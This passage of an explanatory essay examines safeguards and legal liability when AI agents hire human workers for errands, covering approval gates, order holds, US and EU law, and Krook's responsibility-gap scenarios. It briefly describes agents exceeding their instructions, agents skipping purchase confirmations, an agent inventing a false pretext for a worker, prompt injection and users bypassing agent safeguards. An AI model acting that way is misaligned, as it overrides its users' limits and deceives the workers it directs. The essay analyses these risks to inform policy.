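Some details would still be missing, because the agent doesn't know the worker's address until it has hired someone. The software could let the agent add the address later but make it ask again if the price or the flyer changed. This takes the organiser a few minutes, and the whole job is delayed if the organiser is away.

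The privacy objection is mild as long as the plan stays with the user and the provider that already has the conversation. It becomes more serious if the provider sends the plan to every company in the chain to check, because the printer would then learn whom the organiser is hiring.

Mehta and Deshkumar want task platforms to require human approval for listings above a certain price, number of workers or level of risk. They also want MCP software to block high-risk jobs until a human has explicitly agreed. This could prevent an agent from hiring 500 people by mistake, but the notice on the door would fall below any sensible threshold, so no human would have to approve it.

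Plan approval mainly protects against errors. A user who wants to spoil the concert will approve the plan, and a user who hosts their own agent decides whether it requires approval at all.

### Waiting before physical orders

A printer or platform could hold every order for a day and tell the customer what it is about to do. The delay would give people with more information time to act, though it wouldn't identify which orders are harmful.

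*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. An alarm raised after the window closes is too late. In a chain of ordinary orders, the first real evidence may appear near the end, leaving a monitor very little time to raise the alarm.

That definition fits an email better than a printed notice. After the tool call orders the notice, the printer still has to print it and the worker still has to tape it up before the hall closes. A hold would give people more time to cancel.

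Some customers need a letter to go out the same day, and PostalForm sells that service. A company that delayed every order would lose those customers to a faster competitor. Holding only a new account's first few orders would annoy fewer people, but it would be less useful to the concert organiser who has used the same printer for years, because their orders would not be held.

Of the safeguards that don't rely on one company seeing everything, a delay imposed by the printer raises the fewest privacy objections, because nobody has to collect new data. It also works with self-hosted agents, since it applies regardless of what software placed the order. But it only helps if somebody uses the time to review the order. If the only message about the hold goes to an inbox that the agent manages, the organiser may never see it.

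### Telling workers what the job is for

The cold drink in Barcelona shows how much a line about purpose can change a reader's understanding of a task. The excerpt that Mehta and Deshkumar quote doesn't identify the man at the door. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reprints a longer version, which opens with "My human David needs someone to meet him". If that was true, the man was the agent's user and was waiting for his drink.

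A platform could ask for every listing to include the job's purpose and the name of a person the worker can ring. If the flyer listing included "to advertise Saturday's concert", a worker holding 200 flyers with Friday printed on them might well mention the mismatch. This is one of the few safeguards that could have caught the organiser's mistake without relying on the organiser to notice it.

The customer can lie, and a model can write a plausible reason for almost any errand, but the worker can compare the stated reason with what they find on arrival. For example, a worker told to post a notice because the heating has failed would have reason for doubt if the hall were warm and busy. A false statement also gives investigators a written record, which may later help establish what the worker knew.

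Purposes can be private, and someone who pays a stranger to collect a prescription or return a former partner's belongings shouldn't have to explain why. A platform could accept a broad category of purpose for jobs that concern only the customer, and ask for more detail only when a job affects another named person or someone else's property. Self-hosted agents would have to fill in the same form, but the platform would have no provider to ask whether the stated purpose matched the user's original instructions.

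Mehta and Deshkumar also want platforms to warn workers about types of job that people have often abused. These warnings would cost platforms little and would probably help with requests for bulk accounts. Putting them on ordinary errands too would be a mistake, since workers would soon ignore them.

### Reports between companies

To see the orders together, the printer and the task platform would have to exchange information, for example by sending all their orders to a shared system that looks for suspicious combinations. That would expose every customer's errands to find a few harmful ones, so the privacy objection to agent identifiers is stronger here. In the earlier example with 120 names on the list, automatic refusals would also cut off 100 innocent people from two services at once, and most of them would not know why.

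A narrower arrangement seems much easier to defend. If the hall complained about a false notice, the printer could check the complaint, ask the platform to keep its records of the matching job, and leave any disclosure of names to the normal legal process. The shared task references proposed for agents would help the platform find the matching job faster. Each company would need someone to handle such requests, and a small printer might receive one a year.

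This wouldn't have kept the first audience from going home, but it could stop a second notice and would spare investigators some of the work that filled 49 volumes in Lithuania. A self-hosted agent may have no provider to supply the common reference, so matching the two orders would take longer.

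## Who is legally responsible

Suppose nobody catches the wrong date and forty people travel to a locked hall on Friday. They can't sue the agent, because no legal system treats an AI agent as a person. For the same reason, it has no money of its own and no prosecutor can charge it. Any claim has to be against the organiser, the agent provider, one of the services or the worker. Which of them is liable depends on the country and on whether the complaint is about a broken contract, carelessness or a crime.

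No court or regulator seems to have published a decision about an AI agent that hired a person. This may be because there have been few such jobs. RentAHuman's founder said soon after launch that workers had completed about 1,000 tasks, but that he had no tools to count them accurately, according to HRD's *AI's latest side hustle*. For now, lawyers have to rely on older rules and on rulings about chatbots, trading programs and shopping agents.

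### What the user has agreed to buy

In the United States, an order can commit the organiser to pay even if no human on either side looked at it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted (Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*). It covers "electronic agents", which include programs that place orders "without review or action by an individual" (definition quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*). In their official comment, the drafters anticipated software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically" (quoted in TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*).

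Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows the model law, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. That covers the organiser's agent and the printer's ordering system. A program can also form a contract with a person who takes an action they are free to refuse, knowing that the action will complete the deal. A worker who accepts a bounty seems to do this.

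Under US law, the worker's contract is probably with whoever used the agent, just as it would be if that person had filled in the form. JURIST's commentary on RentAHuman therefore goes too far in claiming that no contract law was written to govern such an arrangement. Finding out who used the agent may be much harder than settling the legal question.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the organiser allowed 200 flyers and the agent ordered 2,000. If a human assistant had done this, a US court would consider both actual authority, which is what the organiser permitted, and apparent authority, which is what the organiser's own behaviour led the printer to believe the assistant was permitted to do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies apparent authority to shops whose chatbots promise too much. The printer has an order from the organiser's account, a valid card payment and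 no reason to suspect a limit of 200, so the organiser would probably have to pay. A limit the printer didn't know about doesn't help the organiser, but a signed mandate that the printer had received might.

One objection to applying agency law is that an AI agent can't owe anyone a duty, so it isn't an agent in the legal sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses agency law as a guide to liability but warns against treating software as equivalent to a human agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of the US rules, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the order for 2,000 flyers is the organiser's own, much as if they had typed an extra zero by mistake.

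Under both approaches, the organiser probably has to pay the bill. A human assistant who ignored the limit could owe the organiser compensation, but because software can't owe compensation, the organiser can only claim against the agent provider.

TinyFish reports that a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters proposed a softer rule, which would have treated a program's actions as the user's but allowed defences for malfunction, hijacking, lack of authority and "unpredictable operation". The final act has no such list, so if prompt injection causes an agent to order the wrong thing, a court will have to decide whether the user still has to pay.

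UETA gives some protection against errors. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as letting individuals cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake, and notes that companies can't remove this right in their terms. But the section covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's software, and the individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. It may not cover a wrong date that the organiser's own agent put on the flyer. The right probably also doesn't apply if the printer's website showed a preview, even if only the agent saw it.

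Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls the practical effect of these rules "largely untested" and suggests that the general law of mistake could apply instead. That law usually applies only if the other side knew about or caused the mistake, or if the result is grossly unfair. A printer has no reason to know that the concert is on Saturday, and paying $47 for usable flyers with a wrong date is not grossly unfair.

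In the EU and the UK, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This would help if an agent bought a lamp by mistake. But the right doesn't cover goods made to order, such as the flyers, or food that spoils quickly, such as Fowler's eggs.

Courts elsewhere have also rejected attempts to treat software as a separate party. In Singapore, the currency exchange Quoine cancelled trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price, and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the chatbot part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misled. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* notes that both defendants argued that the software was more than a tool, though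 for opposite reasons. The Canadian case was about negligent advice, so it is weaker evidence about who must pay for an agent's order.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

The people outside the locked hall have no contract with the organiser, so they would have to sue for negligence. They would probably get nothing, because courts in England and California generally don't award compensation in such cases for purely financial losses, such as a wasted train fare. The same rule would apply if the organiser had typed the wrong date personally.

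Suppose the agent tells the worker to stick a flyer to a shop window with strong glue, and removing it ruins the glass. The California Legislature's analysis of a bill called AB 316 gives the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property or person. Under that rule, the shopkeeper would have to show that a careful organiser would have checked the agent's instructions or limited what it could tell workers to do.

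In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, comes from AB 316, which became law in October 2025 (LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025)) and took effect in January 2026. It doesn't apply to prosecutions.

The rule against blaming the agent changes less than it seems to. The shopkeeper still has to prove carelessness, and the defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. An organiser can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent chose the glue, but they can make the rather similar argument that the agent had never given a worker a bad instruction and nobody could have expected one. That argument will get weaker as more people hear about agents that ignored their instructions.

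Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that negligence is hard to apply to users because agents make decisions that users can't foresee. He may be overstating the problem, at least for English law. English courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. An organiser who has an agent put up flyers all over town can foresee that one might cause damage where it is put up, even without predicting that glue would be used. Courts also consider how much effort a precaution would have taken, and reading the worker's instructions takes about a minute.

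### What the agent provider owes

A user who has paid for an agent's mistake may want the money back from its provider. Providers usually try to prevent this in their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a US court might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user, if it finds them unfair enough to be "unconscionable". A user would find it hard to meet that test in a dispute over $47.

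The most important recent US ruling concerns who is accessing a website when an agent does the browsing. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that it had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the order. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026) and considered the customer to be the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

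The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "access" in one anti-hacking statute, at an early stage of the case. It didn't decide who pays for a mistaken order or a broken window. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court was answering a new question on the facts before it. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum* reads too much into the ruling when it argues that users are left with liability they are not ready for.

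Those facts may not apply to other agents. Perplexity's assistant worked through the browser on the customer's computer, sending screenshots to Perplexity and receiving instructions back. Many agents now run on the provider's servers instead, and the court left open whether a provider's control over such an agent could count as access. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu proposes looking at whose errand the agent was running. A provider would share its user's right to enter a site unless it used the visit for its own purposes. This test is sensible because the result doesn't depend on which computer runs the agent. But it decides only whether the agent may enter the site, and an agent allowed to use a printer's website can still order the wrong flyers.

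The EU is making it easier for injured people to claim against providers. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A claimant won't have to prove that the provider was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of it.

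The directive covers death, injury, lost data and damage to property that isn't used only for work. A worker who fell after an agent told them to stand on a bin might have a claim against the agent provider, if the instruction showed that the product was defective. The forty people at the hall would have no claim under it, since they lost only time and money. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so someone injured through a self-hosted agent may have fewer companies to claim against.

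The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so each EU country's own law still governs negligence claims.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, has no special category for agents. As with any other AI system, most of the provider's duties depend on what the agent is for. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes has almost no duties under the act. The volunteer who organises a neighbourhood concert may well be in this position, though a concert promoter wouldn't be.

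The EU AI Act classes choosing workers as a high-risk use of AI, for self-employed work as well as jobs. A company that sold an agent for picking applicants on a task platform would have to design it so that people could oversee it, and a business that used the agent would have to assign someone to do so. It is less clear whether these duties apply when somebody tells a general-purpose agent to "publicise the concert" and it hires someone without being asked to, because the classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intended.

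These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for hiring are due in December 2027. Providers must already design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that posted jobs under the label "human", as many on RentAHuman did, would seem to conflict with that requirement if the worker were in the EU.

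### What the printer and the platform owe

The printer fulfilled its contract by printing the file, unless it also sold proofreading. English and US courts are unlikely to find that it owed the public a duty to check the date. It could commit a crime by knowingly printing something for an illegal purpose, but a concert flyer shows no such purpose.

Task platforms get more protection in the United States than in Europe. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so a claim based only on a harmful listing would probably fail. The law doesn't protect a platform from federal criminal charges or from claims about promises it made itself. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of an illegal listing can lose its protection if it doesn't act quickly. Reporting a suspicious listing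 therefore gives a platform a stronger legal reason to remove it in the EU than in the United States.

JURIST raises the possibility that a platform's terms disclaim responsibility for what agents post. Such a clause may bind customers and workers who accepted the terms, but it doesn't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a shopkeeper with a broken window.

### Crimes committed through an innocent person

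Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. English law deals with unwitting helpers through the doctrine of innocent agency, in which "agent" means a person, not software. Suppose a user knows that a bicycle belongs to somebody else, but calls it "my bicycle" and has an AI agent hire a worker to collect it. The worker believes the bicycle is the user's and so isn't guilty of theft. The law treats the worker as the user's instrument, and the user is guilty of theft as if they had taken the bicycle personally.

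Krook traces the idea through old cases. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man was convicted of murder after he gave his wife a poisoned apple and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. In *Cogan and Leak*, a 1975 rape case, a husband misled another man into believing that the wife consented. A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the other man's conviction and upheld the husband's. Krook writes, incorrectly, that prosecutors did not charge the other man.

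A worker who knows what is going on can't rely on the doctrine. English law requires someone who helps with a crime to know at least its essential facts, and deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. The men who burned the London warehouse therefore couldn't rely on the doctrine.

The doctrine also requires a guilty person who used the innocent one to commit the crime. If the user honestly believed they owned the bicycle, nobody has committed theft. If the user asked only for "some transport" and the AI agent invented the story about the bicycle, the worker and the user may both be innocent, and the AI agent can't be guilty of anything.

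### Krook's scenarios and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers usually answer for defects in what they make, he argued, but they can't fully predict or control a machine that learns. Society then has to ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Krook applies this to agents that hire people. His introduction announces three scenarios:

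| Scenario | Who is liable under present law, according to Krook | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme | The workers, if they knew | A user or developer who intended a crime |
| The user hides their identity | The workers, if they knew; the developer is unlikely to be | The user, and evidence of what they asked for |
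| Several agents divide a job and hire workers separately | The user, if they intended a crime; the workers, if they knew | A clear link between the user's instruction and each step |

He also discusses a group of users, and a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards to commit a crime. He assesses four parties in each of the five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, that of the deliberate criminal. In ten others, the party may be liable depending on what they knew, intended or neglected. He finds no liability in the remaining nine.

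This count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. The victim needs only one guilty party. In the scenario with several agents, a user who intended the crime is still guilty, even if it is hard to prove. The anonymous user is guilty too, but the police can't find them, a problem that isn't specific to AI agents. Only the pyramid scheme shows a real gap in criminal law, since the user wanted nothing illegal.

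Krook also relies on the outdated rule that users who plan one crime and get a bigger one are responsible for the bigger one if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected this rule in 2016, in *R v Jogee*. Foreseeing a crime is now only evidence that someone intended to help with it. A user who asked for a minor fraud and got a major theft could therefore be harder to convict of the theft than he suggests.

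Even in the pyramid scheme example, the user may still be liable. Krook describes the user returning "in shock" after several weeks, and someone who then kept the money or let the scheme continue would be doing so knowingly. For some offences, including damaging property, English law requires only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. If the organiser had already received a complaint about glue on a window and let the agent hire another worker with the same instructions, a prosecutor could argue that the organiser was reckless. Showing recklessness about what an agent might do would help a prosecutor much less in a theft case, because theft requires dishonesty.

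Victims can also be compensated when no one is guilty of a crime. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong, and manufacturers pay for defective products. A court could similarly order someone to repay the pyramid scheme's investors even if no one is criminally guilty.

### The Random Darknet Shopper

Prosecutors have faced one case in which software bought something illegal and had it delivered. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program $100 a week in Bitcoin to spend on random items from a market on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach. The artists displayed the deliveries in a gallery in St. Gallen. The purchases included fake designer jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport, a set of fire brigade master keys and ten ecstasy tablets.

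The program chose at random and had no language model, so it was much simpler than an AI agent. But the legal question was similar, because the artists hadn't chosen the drugs. They still told reporters that they were responsible for everything the program did, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015).

On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor seized the program's computer and its purchases. The stated reason was to protect the public from the drugs. In April the authorities returned everything except the ecstasy, which they had tested and destroyed. They took no further action against the artists (Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*).

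The artists avoided prosecution because of their artistic purpose, not because a program had bought the drugs. By their account, which CryptoNewz (2015) republished from CoinDesk, the prosecutor's order accepted that possessing the drugs was a "reasonable means" of starting a public debate. Reports that the authorities had cleared the "bot" leave out this reason. A person whose agent bought ecstasy while shopping for something else couldn't count on the same treatment.

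A legal analysis quoted in The Mary Sue's *Welp, Computers are Ordering Illegal Drugs From the Internet Now* suggests that, without that purpose, the artists could have been guilty if recklessness were enough for the offence, because they sent the program somewhere it was almost certain to buy something illegal. Swiss law would probably go further, since it treats people as acting intentionally if they consider a crime possible and accept that it may happen. An organiser who sends an agent to an ordinary printing company doesn't accept any such risk. The case is a weak precedent, though, because no court ruled on it.

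### Krook's proposals

Krook would extend the responsibility of users, developers and workers. He rejects punishing agents because a user could open a new chat and commit the same crime again.

He proposes strict liability for users, without proof of intent or carelessness, when the risks are common knowledge. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under England's Animals Act 1971, but the comparison supports a narrower rule than the one he wants. The Act makes keepers pay compensation but doesn't make them criminals. Keepers of dangerous species, such as tigers, are liable even if the animal had always seemed tame, but keepers of animals such as dogs are generally liable only if they knew about the individual animal's dangerous habits. An agent that orders flyers seems closer to the second group.

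Making users pay for damage is fairly easy to defend. The user chooses the agent, gives it money, benefits from its work and can stop using it. Insurance could cover occasional damage, such as a broken window. A criminal conviction is different because it can make someone lose their job, and no insurer can take on the conviction for them. Where a risk is common knowledge, offences based on recklessness or negligence already cover many users who ignore it. Strict criminal liability would mainly add users who took reasonable care but were unlucky.

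Krook also suggests a new offence of deliberately bypassing an agent's safeguards. He acknowledges that it could apply to researchers who test those safeguards. A person who bypasses them to commit a crime is already guilty of that crime if it goes ahead, so the new offence would matter mostly when the police stop someone before the crime happens or can't prove that the person committed it.

Krook's proposals for developers are more promising. Australian courts can infer what a company intended from the systems it operates, without finding a guilty manager. The High Court applied this approach in 2024, in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*. Krook would let courts find a developer reckless because it had poor testing and no proper safety process. That would fit a provider that knew its agent often skipped purchase confirmations and kept selling it unchanged, and the evidence would be in the provider's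 own records. He would also add strict liability for harm on the scale of a chemical spill, but this would rarely apply to an agent that orders flyers.

Krook's proposal for workers is his weakest. He argues at length that someone who can't know the purpose of a job is innocent, but then proposes strict liability for them too when the risk is common knowledge. If a worker asks about the bicycle, sees a convincing receipt and collects it, strict liability would convict them even though they did everything a careful person could. Convicting them wouldn't make the next worker more careful, since there was nothing more to check. It would probably drive cautious people off the platform and leave those who most needed the money.

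Krook also suggests a better rule, that workers may come to owe a duty of reasonable care. In his example, an agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money. The worker should question the request and refuse it if the answer makes no sense. This is the ordinary negligence standard, and it takes into account what the worker could find out.

The greater danger for workers may be that they are easy to find. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how blame can shift to the nearest human, whether or not that person had much control. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. When an AI agent hires someone for a task, the nearest human is the worker, whose face is on the shop's camera. Krook notes that if the user is anonymous, the police will have a strong incentive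 to hold the worker responsible.

### The worker's employment status

A worker's rights depend largely on whether the law treats them as an employee, and courts disagree about this even for drivers. JURIST reports that the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are entitled to the minimum wage, but an Amsterdam appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. It argues that AI agents strengthen the case for treating workers as employees, because control is an important sign of employment and "few things specify a task as exactly as a machine that cannot make exceptions".

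The argument is stronger for someone who spends 30 hours a week collecting data through one platform than for someone who puts up flyers once for $30. The second person looks more like a self-employed odd-job worker, even if the instructions are detailed. Agents also make exceptions, as Luna did for a worker who was late for 17 shifts. Andon avoided the question by employing its staff directly.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, will help some platform workers. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that they are employed unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

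But the presumption was designed for companies such as delivery apps, which run the software that gives the orders. On RentAHuman, the detailed instructions may come from a customer's agent. The platform could argue that it controlled very little, and the presumption doesn't apply to the customer.

### Injury, unpaid work and whom to sue

Employees who get hurt at work in the United States can usually claim from their employer's insurance without proving that anyone was careless. A self-employed worker who falls off a ladder while putting up flyers generally has to sue. California courts presume that someone who hires an independent contractor also hands them responsibility for safety, even when the contractor works alone, so the organiser who hired the worker would usually win.

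An exception applies if the customer kept control over how the contractor did the job and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury. The organiser would still be protected if the agent only asked for flyers to be put on noticeboards, but might not be if it told the worker exactly where to put the ladder. AB 316 would stop the organiser from arguing in defence that the agent chose the spot by itself. Detailed instructions may therefore make a user more likely to be liable for an injury, even if they aren't enough to make the worker an employee.

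An unpaid worker's best claim is under the contract, if there is one. A person who did the job after the agent accepted them can demand the fee. Someone who sent photographs with their application and never heard back probably has no contract. In many US states, they could still argue that the customer used their work and should pay a reasonable price for it, but they would need evidence of that use.

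The defendant would normally be the person or company whose agent posted the job. Under ordinary agency rules in England and the US, a customer can be bound by a deal even if the worker didn't know the customer existed at the time. HRD points out that the customer may be an anonymous developer in another country who pays in cryptocurrency. The platform may have payment details that identify the customer, but the worker might need a court order to see them.

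All this is a lot of trouble for the median bounty of $25. In 2025, the court fee for the smallest claims in England and Wales was £35, which a worker who wins can usually get back. Most workers who don't get paid will use the platform's dispute process, and few will go further if that fails.
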